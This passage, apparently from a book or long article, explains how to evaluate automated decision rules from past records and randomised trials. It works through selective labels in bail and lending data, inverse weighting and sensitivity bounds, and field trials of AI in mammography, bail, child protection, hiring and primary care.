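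Bellot and colleagues also ask whether behaviour reveals how fair or harmful an agent's decisions are according to its own world model. For fairness, they compare a person's expected result with the result the same person would have had as a member of another group. Any record of behaviour is compatible with no difference between the two, so an outsider can never establish from behaviour alone that an agent is knowingly unfair in this sense. Behaviour alone also can't establish that the agent is close to fair, but it does partly reveal harm. The paper's printed formula for harm must be wrong, because it gives a minimum of 10 in 100 for the two drugs even though drug A harms nobody. The paper's own definition gives the range found earlier, 0 to 40 in 100.

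The assumption that the outsider can measure the agent's objective matters most. A medical system might have learned to pursue something that merely accompanied good results in training. The outsider can still rule out some of the system's future choices if they know that this objective and good results nearly always went together, but can't use the record to rule out any choice if they know nothing about how the two are related.

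## Estimating consequences from records of past decisions

Courts, lenders and hospitals hold records of millions of decisions, so a designer can test a new rule on past cases before applying it to people. Estimating how a new rule would perform from records made under an old one is called off-policy evaluation. The main difficulty is that the old rule also determined which outcomes were observed.

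### What a judge's refusal hides

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court later records whether released defendants came to their hearings, but nobody learns whether the jailed defendants would have come. The records therefore contain outcomes only for people a judge considered safe enough to release. Courts thus have the same selective labels problem as lenders ("label" is the machine-learning word for a recorded outcome).

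The problem is worst when judges notice things that the records leave out. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) gives a stylised example. Suppose some young defendants have a gang tattoo that strongly predicts trouble, and judges detain everyone who has one. The data contain age but not tattoos. Outcomes are then recorded only for young defendants without tattoos, so a model trained on the data will rate all young defendants as low-risk. A court that followed these ratings would also release the young defendants with tattoos.

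The missing information is one-sided, however. A defendant in jail can't skip a hearing, so if a new rule would have detained someone whom the judge released, the evaluator knows the effect on missed hearings. The evaluator has to guess only when the new rule would have released someone whom the judge detained. Similarly, only people who receive a loan can default on it. A stricter rule is therefore much easier to evaluate than a more lenient one. But *Efficient Causal Decision Making with One-sided Feedback* (Chu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard methods of causal evaluation do not directly apply to such data.

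### Contraction

Himabindu Lakkaraju and others used this asymmetry in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their method, contraction, requires judges who are assigned similar cases, ideally at random, but release different shares of defendants.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 100 cases. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, of whom 18 miss a hearing. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss one. The evaluator ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by the model's risk score and removes the ten with the highest scores, as if the model had sent them to jail. That leaves 80 released defendants, the same number as under the strict judge. If six of the ten had missed a hearing, 12 missed hearings remain, compared with the strict judge's 14. Removing ten people at random would have left 16 on average, so the strict judge does better than chance and the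 model does better than the strict judge. The evaluator knows whether each of the 90 defendants missed a hearing because the lenient judge released them all.

Contraction can't evaluate a rule that releases more people than the most lenient judge does. It also tests the lenient judge and the model in combination, since the model can't release any of the ten people whom the judge detained. If that judge is unusually good at spotting dangers that the records omit, contraction overstates how well the model would perform alone.

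### The New York bail study

Kleinberg and colleagues applied this idea to arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. Of about 1.46 million cases, 758,027 involved a decision about pretrial release. The team set 203,338 of these aside for a final check, trained a model on 443,751 and reported results on the remaining 110,938. The model was an average of many small decision trees. It used the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not race. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. New York law required judges to consider only this risk, so "crime" in the study's main results means failure to appear.

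Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%. The model gave this group a 62.6% chance of failing to appear in court, and 56.3% of those released did fail to appear. The six-point gap could mean that judges released the safer members of the group or that the model overestimated the risk. Either way, those released failed to appear nearly four times as often as the average released defendant.

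That could have been deliberate, since a judge who thinks jail is very harmful might knowingly release high-risk defendants. To test this, the team compared stricter with more lenient judges. Which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working that day, and within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, defendants' recorded characteristics did not vary systematically with the judge's leniency. The team sorted judges into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the second group had ranked defendants as the model did, all of its extra detainees would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third did.

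The table compares what stricter judges achieved, relative to the most lenient fifth, with what contraction by predicted risk would have achieved.

| | Extra defendants detained (percentage points) | Fall in failures to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth, actual | 6.6 | 9.9% |
| Model, detaining equally many | 6.6 | 20.1% |
| Model, achieving the same fall | 2.8 | 9.9% |
| All four stricter fifths on average, actual | 13.0 | 18.7% |
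| Model, detaining equally many | 13.0 | 32.9% |
| Model, achieving the same fall | 6.3 | 18.7% |

The lenient judges might still have been better at choosing whom to release, in ways the data don't capture. If so, the defendants they released would have behaved better than similar-looking defendants released by stricter judges. The team trained a model only on defendants released by the lenient judges. Its predictions for defendants released by the stricter judges matched what happened, which is evidence against such a hidden skill.

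The study's best-known figures come from a broader simulation, in which the model made every decision and so released some people whom judges had detained. In the journal version, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) report up to 24.7% less crime with the same number of people in jail, or up to 41.9% fewer people in jail with no more crime. The team assumed that detained defendants would have had the same outcomes as released defendants with similar records, which could be wrong for the reason the tattoo example shows.

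The working paper therefore includes a worst case, which assumes that everyone the most lenient judges would have detained would have failed to appear. Under this assumption, the model could still reduce crime by roughly 14% or the number of people in jail by roughly 19%, which are 58.3% and 44.2% of its original reductions. Much of the gain remains because most of it comes from detaining high-risk people whom judges had released, and whose outcomes are therefore known. The result still depends on lenient and strict judges receiving similar cases.

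The team also tested whether the judges' unrecorded information improved their decisions. They trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded features, then used its predictions in place of those decisions. The predicted decisions were much better than the real ones. Whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern, such as a defendant's appearance or the judge's mood, seems to have made their decisions worse on average.

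A rule that reduces failures to appear could still do harm in other ways, such as by increasing violence, which judges may care about more. In the simulation, ranking people by their risk of failing to appear also reduced rearrests by 11.1% and rearrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. A model trained specifically on those three crimes reduced them by 57.3%. Black and Hispanic people made up about the same share of those jailed under the main model (90.1%) as under the judges (88.9%), and other versions of the rule reduced racial disparities while still reducing crime or jailing. Results were similar in data on 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties, where the model reduced crime, defined to include rearrest, by 18.8% at the same release rate.

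### Weighting the cases that were approved

Many lenders have no equivalent of randomly assigned judges, but their records may show how likely each kind of applicant was to get a loan. An evaluator can use these probabilities and the approved applicants' outcomes to estimate what would have happened if the refused applicants had received loans.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender whose loan officers approve most applicants of type A and few of type B. A repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 4.

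| | Type A | Type B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Probability of approval | 0.9 | 0.2 | |
| Approved | 540 | 80 | 620 |
| Repaid | 486 | 56 | 542 |
| Defaulted | 54 | 24 | 78 |
| Earned under the old rule | 270 | −40 | 230 |
| Earned, divided by probability of approval | 300 | −200 | 100 |

Suppose the lender wants to estimate what it would earn by approving all 1,000 applicants. The 620 approved loans earned 230, or about 0.37 each, and scaling that up to 1,000 loans gives 371. This estimate is far too high, because As were 87% of approved applicants but are only 60% of all applicants. Inverse weighting corrects the mix by dividing each approved applicant by their chance of approval. An A had a 0.9 chance, so each approved A counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.1 applicants. A B had a 0.2 chance, so each approved B counts as 1/0.2, or five. With these weights, the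 As would earn 300 and the Bs would lose 200, so approving everyone would earn 100, less than half of the 230 earned under the old rule.

The same records can also evaluate other rules. In general, let $x_i$ be the recorded features of case $i$, $d_i$ the decision made and $r_i$ the resulting payoff (zero for a refusal). If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities that the old and new rules give to that decision, the estimate for the new rule is

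$$\hat V=\sum_i \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(d_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(d_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i.$$

A rule that approves every A and no B would earn 300, which beats both the old rule and approving everyone.

Large weights make the estimate noisy. If one more approved B had defaulted instead of repaying, the lender would have earned 5 less, but the estimate for approving everyone would have fallen by 25. Chance variation in who repays gives the estimate a standard error of about 110, so a 95% interval runs from about −115 to 315. If officers had approved only one B in 50, each approved B would have had a weight of 50, and one extra default would have lowered the estimate by 250.

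The problem grows quickly with the number of decisions in each case. Suppose a doctor chooses between two doses every day for ten days and is equally likely to choose either one. Only about one patient in 1,024 will receive any particular schedule of doses. To evaluate that schedule, the evaluator multiplies the ten daily weights, so each patient who received it counts as 1,024 people.

The doubly robust estimator combines the weights with a model that predicts each applicant's payoff. It adds up the predictions for all applicants, approved or not, then corrects the total by adding the prediction errors among the approved, weighted as above. Suppose the model predicts that a loan to a B earns 0.1, when it actually loses 0.5. The predictions for 400 Bs add up to 40. The 80 approved Bs were predicted to earn 8 but lost 40, an error of −48, which becomes −240 after division by 0.2. The total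 is 40 − 240 = −200, the same as before. Now suppose the model is right but the evaluator thinks the approval probability was 0.4. The predictions add up to −200 and there is no error to correct, so the answer is again −200. If the model and the probability are both wrong, the answer is 40 − 120 = −80. The estimator therefore needs only one of the two to be right, and a good payoff model usually reduces the noise as well.

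### Two ways to break the estimate

Both methods assume that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded features would have repaid at the same rate. But loan officers may have had reasons they didn't record, perhaps because they met the Bs and picked the better ones. Suppose the 320 refused Bs would have repaid only 55% of the time, compared with 70% for the approved Bs. Then 176 of them would have repaid and 144 would have defaulted, for a loss of 400. Including the 40 lost on the approved Bs and the 300 earned on As, the true total is −140. The records would be the same, so inverse weighting would still give 100. The doubly robust estimator would be just as wrong, because its payoff model for Bs is also fitted only to the approved ones.

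The estimate also fails if officers never approved a B, because the weight would be one divided by zero. Loans to As would still earn 300, but loans to the 400 Bs could lose 1,600 if they all defaulted or earn 400 if they all repaid, so the data are consistent with any total from −1,300 to 700. A model could still produce a single number by extrapolating from As to Bs, but that number would be based on assumptions about Bs, not on records of lending to them.

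De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for selection often fail in such settings even when the records omit nothing that mattered. They propose adding to the data from cases where experts consistently agree. This may be reasonable when doctors all decline to test a patient with no symptoms. But a lender that treated its officers' agreement as proof that Bs would default would be assuming what the evaluation was meant to find out.

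### Putting limits on hidden differences

An evaluator who can't rule out hidden differences can ask how large they would have to be to change the conclusion. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, developed a general method for this. ("Unobserved confounding" means that something missing from the records affected both the decision and the outcome.) Let $Y^*=1$ if an applicant would default if given a loan, and let $D=1$ if she received one. For applicants with features $x$, the hidden difference is

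$$\delta(x)=P(Y^*=1\mid D=0,x)-P(Y^*=1\mid D=1,x).$$

The true default rate among all applicants with features $x$ is the rate among those approved plus $\delta(x)$ times the share refused. In the example where officers approved the better Bs, $\delta$ is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. Officers refused 80% of Bs, so the default rate for all Bs is 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.42.

The evaluator doesn't know $\delta$ but may be willing to assume limits on it. Inverse weighting assumes that it is zero. At the other extreme, assuming nothing about refused applicants gives a range of −1,290 to 610 for approving everyone, even in the original example with 80 approved Bs. Rambachan and colleagues' method covers every assumption in between. The evaluator could assume, for example, that refused applicants default at between two thirds and one and a half times the rate of approved applicants of the same type. Refused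 Bs would then default between 20% and 45% of the time, and refused As between about 7% and 15%, so the total for approving everyone would lie between −155 and 270.

That range includes both a loss and a profit larger than the old rule's 230, so it doesn't show whether approving everyone would be better. We can learn more if we assume that refused applicants default $\Gamma$ times as often as approved ones, with the same $\Gamma$ for both types. Approving everyone then earns $610-510\,\Gamma$. The profit disappears once $\Gamma$ reaches about 1.2, which could easily be true. But approving everyone beats the old rule only if $\Gamma$ is less than about 0.75, which would mean that officers refused safer applicants than they approved, perhaps out of prejudice. An evaluator who thinks that unlikely can advise against approving everyone without knowing whether it would make a profit.

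Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. The bank knew whether someone defaulted only if it had approved the loan and the applicant had accepted the terms, so applicants' own choices also shaped the data. An analysis that ignored hidden differences would suggest that a benchmark credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes than for those with lower ones. The team calculated a "breakdown" level, the size of hidden difference at which this disparity could vanish. People who know the bank can then judge whether a difference of that size is plausible. The team also built new credit scores under different assumptions about the refused applicants. These scores differed considerably in which applicants they rated as low or high risk, so the choice of assumption could affect who gets a loan.

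An evaluator can sometimes use data instead of judgement to set limits on the hidden difference. A refused applicant may have a credit card from another bank, and default on the card can serve as a proxy for default on the loan. Suppose 20% of refused Bs default on a card, and card and loan outcomes agree for 70% of approved Bs. If they would agree equally often for refused Bs, then between 10% and 50% of refused Bs would have defaulted on the loan. The range is wide because the evaluator doesn't know how many of the disagreements are defaults only on the card and how many are defaults only on the loan. The evaluator also can't check the assumption of equal agreement, because refused Bs have no loan outcomes.

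### Extrapolating from lenient judges

Random assignment of cases can also narrow the range of possible outcomes. In the contraction example, the lenient judge released 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them missed a hearing. If all 100 had been released, the rate of missed hearings would have been 18% if all ten detained defendants had appeared, and 28% if none had. The strict judge's cases give a wider range, from 14% to 34%. Since both judges receive similar cases, the lenient judge's range applies to the strict judge's defendants too. If a judge released everyone, the exact rate would be known.

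Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, estimate the misconduct rate that such a "supremely lenient" judge would have seen. They compare misconduct among released defendants across judges with different release rates, then extend the pattern to a release rate of 100%. In the invented example, the rate of missed hearings among those released is 17.5% for the judge who releases 80% and 20% for the judge who releases 90%. A straight line through these points reaches 22.5% at full release. Without assuming a trend, the data allow any rate from 18% to 28%. The estimate would be too low if the people whom every judge detains are much more likely to miss hearings than the trend suggests. The extrapolation is more reliable when some judges already release nearly everyone.

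Arnold and colleagues used this technique to study racial discrimination by risk scores in New York's bail system. They compared Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning what they would have done if released. In the 2024 working version of the paper, a conventional model scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than white defendants with the same potential, probably because it relies on inputs such as past convictions, which can reflect biased policing as well as a person's own conduct. The team adjusted each input to remove the average racial gap among people with the same potential, then fitted a new model. This eliminated the gap in scores and reduced the mean squared error by 12.1%, partly because the new model took detained defendants into account.

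Both results depend on the extrapolation, because nobody saw how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. The adjustment also uses each defendant's race explicitly, which could be unlawful under American anti-discrimination law, though the paper describes the legal status of this practice as unclear.

### When the people change too

Even a good estimate describes the population that produced the records. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) considers a hospital that wants to adopt a model developed at another hospital, where doctors recorded the relevant outcome only for patients they chose to test. The adopting hospital has data on its patients' features but not their outcomes. The evaluator has to correct both for who was tested and for differences between the two hospitals' patients.

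The loan example shows how the two corrections combine. Suppose the lender opens a branch in a town where 30% of applicants are As and 70% are Bs, and each type behaves as it did before. Bs made up 40% of the old applicants, so each approved B now gets a weight of (0.7/0.4)/0.2 = 8.75 instead of 5. Each approved A gets (0.3/0.6)/0.9, or about 0.56. If the lender approved 1,000 applicants in the new town, it would earn 150 on As and lose 350 on Bs, a net loss of 200. Ulichney and Coston use the same kind of weights to estimate a model's prediction error in the new population, and add a doubly robust correction.

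Their method requires four assumptions:

- Among patients with the same recorded features, testing was unrelated to the outcome.
- Patients with the same features have the same chance of the outcome in both hospitals.
- Every kind of patient had some chance of being tested at the first hospital.
- No kind of patient is vastly more common at the new hospital than at the old one.

The data can't reveal whether either of the first two is true.

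Ulichney and Coston tested the method on records from American intensive care units. They trained a model at one fairly typical hospital and evaluated it for three hospitals whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. In one set of tests, they used real patients but simulated the outcomes so they knew the right answer. Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. Correcting only for the differences in patients overstated the model's error, and this bias grew as testing depended more strongly on patients' features. Their estimator's advantage was less clear for total error, which includes noise as well as bias. At two hospitals, a method that made only one of the corrections did about equally well, and at the third, the results were too uncertain to rank the methods.

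The team then used real laboratory results, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. One example was a raised level of troponin, a sign of heart damage. In some cases the choice of method made a large difference to the estimate of the model's error. For BNP, a blood marker of heart strain, the uncorrected estimate was much lower than the corrected one at two of the three hospitals. Here nobody could check which estimate was right, because the untested patients had no results.

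Ulichney and Coston also tested their estimator on simulated data that violated its assumptions. It performed fairly well when some kinds of patients were rarely tested or when the two populations overlapped little. Every method became more biased as a hidden factor affecting both testing and the outcome grew stronger, and also when similar patients had different outcomes in the two places. Even a perfect estimate would give only the model's prediction error at the new hospital, not its effect on patients.

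### Outcomes nobody logged and actions nobody tried

No weighting method can recover an outcome that was never measured for anyone. The New York data include missed hearings and rearrests but not what happened to the people in jail, although Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that detention makes a guilty finding more likely and reduces later employment. The simulation could estimate how many fewer people would go to jail, but not how much better off those people would be. Similarly, a lender's file on the baker ends with the refusal. Even Delis and colleagues' income estimates leave out any owner who closed her business and never applied again.

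Past records don't show what would have happened if someone had taken an action that nobody took. If a court has never sent defendants text messages about their hearings, its files can't show whether messages would work better than jail. Similarly, a lender's records can't show the results of making loans at an interest rate it has never offered.

Automation can make this problem worse. Loan officers disagree with one another, and judges vary in strictness, so similar people receive different decisions and an evaluator can compare them. A computer that applies a fixed cutoff approves everyone on one side and nobody on the other. Every applicant's probability of approval is then either 1 or 0, and inverse weighting can't estimate how those with a probability of 0 would have fared if approved. The evaluator can still compare applicants just above and just below the cutoff, as Delis and colleagues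 did. A lender can preserve some evidence by approving a few applicants at random.

The gap in the records can persist when a lender keeps updating its rule using the outcomes of its own decisions. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo prove that simple ways of handling the missing outcomes do not guarantee fair treatment over time, even if fairness is the stated goal. Their alternative predicts the missing outcomes and accounts for how certain the predictions are. In partly simulated environments, it did about as well as a system given every outcome.

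A new rule can also change people's behaviour, as performativity implies, and records from before the rule can't contain those reactions. None of the New York judges had seen the model's scores when they made their decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation assumes that judges would always follow the model. If judges sometimes overruled it, the results could be better or worse than the simulation suggests. The team concluded that only a trial in real courts could measure the actual effect.

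## Randomised trials of automated decisions in the field

A randomised trial assigns cases by chance to either a new system or the old one. The assignment does not depend on a defendant's tattoo or a loan officer's impressions, so in a large trial the two groups are alike on average, even in features that nobody recorded.

This makes trials especially useful to a designer who cannot model the outcome. Let $Z=1$ for cases that chance sends to the new system and $Z=0$ for the others. The average effect of sending a case to the new system is

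$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z=0],$$

and estimating it only requires measuring what happened in each group. A lender that had never thought of unlicensed lenders could still discover that its refusals leave people poorer, provided it measured their incomes. The result is still only an average over many people, though.

### What chance can assign

The most direct design randomises the decision itself. A lender could approve a random half of the applicants near its cutoff. A court can't jail people at random, but it can randomise whether the judge sees a risk score before deciding. The trial then measures the effect of giving judges the score, whether or not they use it. Other trials randomise staff or whole sites, usually because a person who has used a system on one case can't forget about it on the next.

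*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) explains that randomising access to a score also avoids part of the selective labels problem. In such a trial, a judge might hear 1,000 cases without the score and 1,000 with it.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 500 | 530 |
| Released, new crime | 200 | 190 |
| Detained | 300 | 280 |

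The judge makes an error by releasing someone who commits a crime or by detaining someone who would not have committed one. Nobody knows how many of the detained defendants would have committed no crime. But if $N$ of every 1,000 defendants would commit no crime when released, $N$ is about the same in both groups, because defendants were assigned to them at random. Without the score, the judge wrongly detains $N-500$ people and makes $200+(N-500)=N-300$ errors in total. With the score, the total is $190+(N-530)=N-340$, so the score prevents 40 errors, whatever $N$ is. This calculation is valid only if the score affects defendants solely through the judge's decision, so the judge must not tell them about it.

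### Finding more cancers and preventing later ones

Swedish women have a mammogram every 18 months to two years, and two radiologists normally read each one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which an AI system decided how many radiologists would read each mammogram. The system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, with the AI's help in spotting suspicious areas. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to the usual one.

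Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear. The first two percentages are the share of all known cancers that were found at screening. The rest are "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. Finding more cancers at screening raises this share even if the number of interval cancers stays the same.

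Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 of every 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, which is 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, and that there were about 82 and 93 interval cancers. Screening with AI therefore found roughly 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and earlier treatment may have helped those women. Others may have been growing too slowly ever to cause trouble, and those women would have been treated unnecessarily. These figures don't show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

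The trial's main aim was more modest: to rule out a rise in interval cancers of 20% or more, which the team had decided in advance would be enough to accept the AI procedure. The upper limit of 18% meets that criterion. Since the procedure also reduces radiologists' workload, a screening programme has good reason to consider it. The result is not evidence that the AI spares women later cancers, and the analysis did not cover deaths.

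### Risk scores for judges

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation on bail. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff gave the PSA to the official deciding on release only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not manipulate which cases got the PSA, because only one clerk knew which number was next.

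*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) found that giving judges Public Safety Assessment (PSA) risk scores had little overall effect on their decisions or on defendants' behaviour. After a year of follow-up on 1,891 defendants, about 27% of those in the PSA group and 28% in the other group had committed a new crime. With samples of this size, the data are compatible with anything from a decrease of about five percentage points in the share committing a new crime to an increase of three.

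*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results, using a two-year follow-up. Officials responded to the PSA. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% were free to go without paying bail when officials saw the PSA, compared with 58% when they didn't. But the rate of new crime was 28% with the PSA and 27% without it, and there was no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

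Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons: the PSA did not distinguish risk well in Dane County, and bail itself deterred few people. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without bail but not if they had to pay. If that share also applies to the high-risk defendants whose decisions changed, moving 13 of every 100 high-risk defendants to cash bail would prevent less than one crime per 100 defendants ($0.13\times0.05\approx0.0065$). A score that perfectly predicted who is dangerous would have the same limit, because it would not show whom bail would deter.

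*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proposes scores that also take account of what would happen under each possible decision. It illustrates them with a similar trial in Utah, which covered 9,855 cases and randomised by defendant, so anyone arrested again stayed in the same group. Judges in Utah were generally harsher than the PSA's recommendations, whereas officials in Dane County tended to be more lenient than them. Using the same scoring tool could therefore push decisions in opposite directions in the two places, so it is risky to generalise from one county.

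Neither county let the PSA decide alone, but the Dane County data can be used to bound how well it would have done. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that it would have made significantly more errors about missed court dates and violent crime than the officials did. In particular, it would more often have imposed cash bail on people who would have stayed out of trouble without bail.

### Risk scores for child-protection workers

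A risk score seems to have done more good in Colorado. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect to a child-protection hotline, a team of social workers has a few minutes to decide whether to send an investigator. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a tool that scores each reported child from 1 to 20 by the child's chance of being placed in foster care within two years. The 17-month trial included 4,681 children in one large county. It randomly assigned each household to have its score shown to the team or hidden, and a household kept its assignment if it was reported again. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

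Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. Teams with the score did not investigate more families overall, but they investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health. They did not simply follow the score.

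The tool used the family's history with the authorities but not the new allegation, which the team had just heard. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score saved the team some work on the family's history, so they could focus more on what had changed. The law did not allow Grimon and Mills to test the tool without human oversight, but their indirect estimates suggest that it would have done worse alone than with the team.

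The evidence is weaker than readers may infer from the headline figure. If the tool had no effect, chance would move the index at least this far, up or down, about 5% of the time. The team specified the six measures in advance but not how to combine them. The most striking result, that 60% fewer children were in the worst 1% of the index, was not in the original plan either. Children referred near the end of the trial had little time to show any effect, though this would tend to hide a benefit.

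Hospital visits are a proxy for maltreatment, which doctors seldom record explicitly. If the tool led parents to avoid hospitals, children would seem safer than they were. Visits could also overstate maltreatment just after an investigation, when a caseworker may send a neglected child to a doctor, so Grimon and Mills left out visits in the first 30 days.

### Job interviews by an AI

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes a trial with a recruitment company that was filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The company received 70,884 applications during the study. Applicants who passed an initial screening were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. In all three groups, a human recruiter decided whether to make an offer after reviewing the interview and a standardised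 test.

Of the applicants assigned to an AI interviewer, 9.73% got an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. These gains came even though 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the AI had technical problems in 7% of interviews. The company's recruiters had forecast that AI interviews would lead to fewer offers and worse retention.

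In the group that could choose, 78% chose the AI, and they had lower language and analytical scores than those who chose a human. If the company had let everyone choose instead of assigning people at random, a comparison of the results would probably have made the AI look worse than it was.

When more applicants receive offers, more of them start and stay, so the overall figures don't show whether the AI helped recruiters choose better workers. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to still be employed after a month. But this comparison is not fully randomised, because the interview influenced who received an offer. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

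These are all outcomes for the employer. The trial did not measure whether the people hired would have found better jobs elsewhere, or what happened to those rejected. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, also notes that the trial covered only one provider, one labour market and one type of job. The company supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there.

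### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a program called AI Consult to check clinicians' notes during a visit and suggest changes to the diagnosis or treatment. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied an earlier version over nearly 40,000 visits. According to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*, clinicians with the program made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study did not establish whether the reduction in errors made patients healthier, as would be expected.

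Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested this in 16 Penda clinics. They randomised 103 clinical officers, the mid-level practitioners who treat most patients, rather than the patients themselves, because an officer who learned something from the AI might apply it to the next patient. The officers saw 9,691 patients in the trial between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

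Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI advice and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The direction changed because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker, a simple comparison mixes the effect of the AI with that of the clinic. The adjusted difference was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

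Randomising clinicians instead of patients also makes a trial less precise, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. If each clinician has $m$ patients and the correlation between their outcomes is $\rho$, the sample is worth only as much as one that is smaller by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

The officers had about 91 patients each. If $\rho$ were just 0.01, the factor would be 1.9, and the 9,347 patients in the main analysis would provide about as much information as 4,900 patients randomised individually.

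The AI clearly improved the officers' notes. With AI, the odds that experts judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were about 1.7 times as high, and the same was true of the treatment plan. This didn't lead to a measurable drop in treatment failure, and there are several possible reasons. Most patients recover anyway, so there was little room for improvement. Officers also fully followed the AI's advice in only 19.5% of 1,000 cases where it had raised its most serious kind of alert, although experts rated about 92% of that advice as safe and appropriate. Or the AI may have produced a benefit too small for the trial to detect.

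### Accurate warnings about school dropouts

Schools in the United States also use risk scores to identify students who might drop out. In 2014 the US Department of Education ran a trial that randomised whole schools, since teachers and counsellors in one school share information about students. The trial included 73 schools with roughly 38,000 students, and about half of the schools introduced an early warning system. After a year these schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but the system had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades. A year was too short to learn much about graduation.

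Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) summarise that trial in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. They studied graduation itself over a much longer period, with data on more than 200,000 students but no random assignment. Wisconsin's system estimated each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time, and its predictions were good. Nearly 97% of students it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it labelled high-risk.

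Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect of the warnings by comparing students just above and just below a cutoff between risk categories, much as Delis and colleagues did with loans. A higher-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5%, but the 95% interval ran from −2% to 12%, so the warnings may have helped a lot or not at all. The estimate applies only to students near a cutoff.

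An accurate warning helps a student only if someone acts on it effectively. Liu and colleagues report that the state gave schools no specific instructions on how to respond to the scores and did not systematically record what help students received. Evaluators therefore can't tell whether students received help that didn't work or received no help at all. Perdomo and colleagues argue that the individual scores may not have been needed, because data about schools and districts alone, such as their size and budget, identified students in need of help about as well. Five schools accounted for 10% of all the state's dropouts.

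### Estimating late outcomes from early ones

Students graduate years after a warning, and a lender that has to decide next year cannot wait five years to see how a loan affects an owner's income. Evaluators therefore use proxy outcomes. The surrogate index, a method developed by Susan Athey and others, combines several early measures to estimate the effect on a late outcome.

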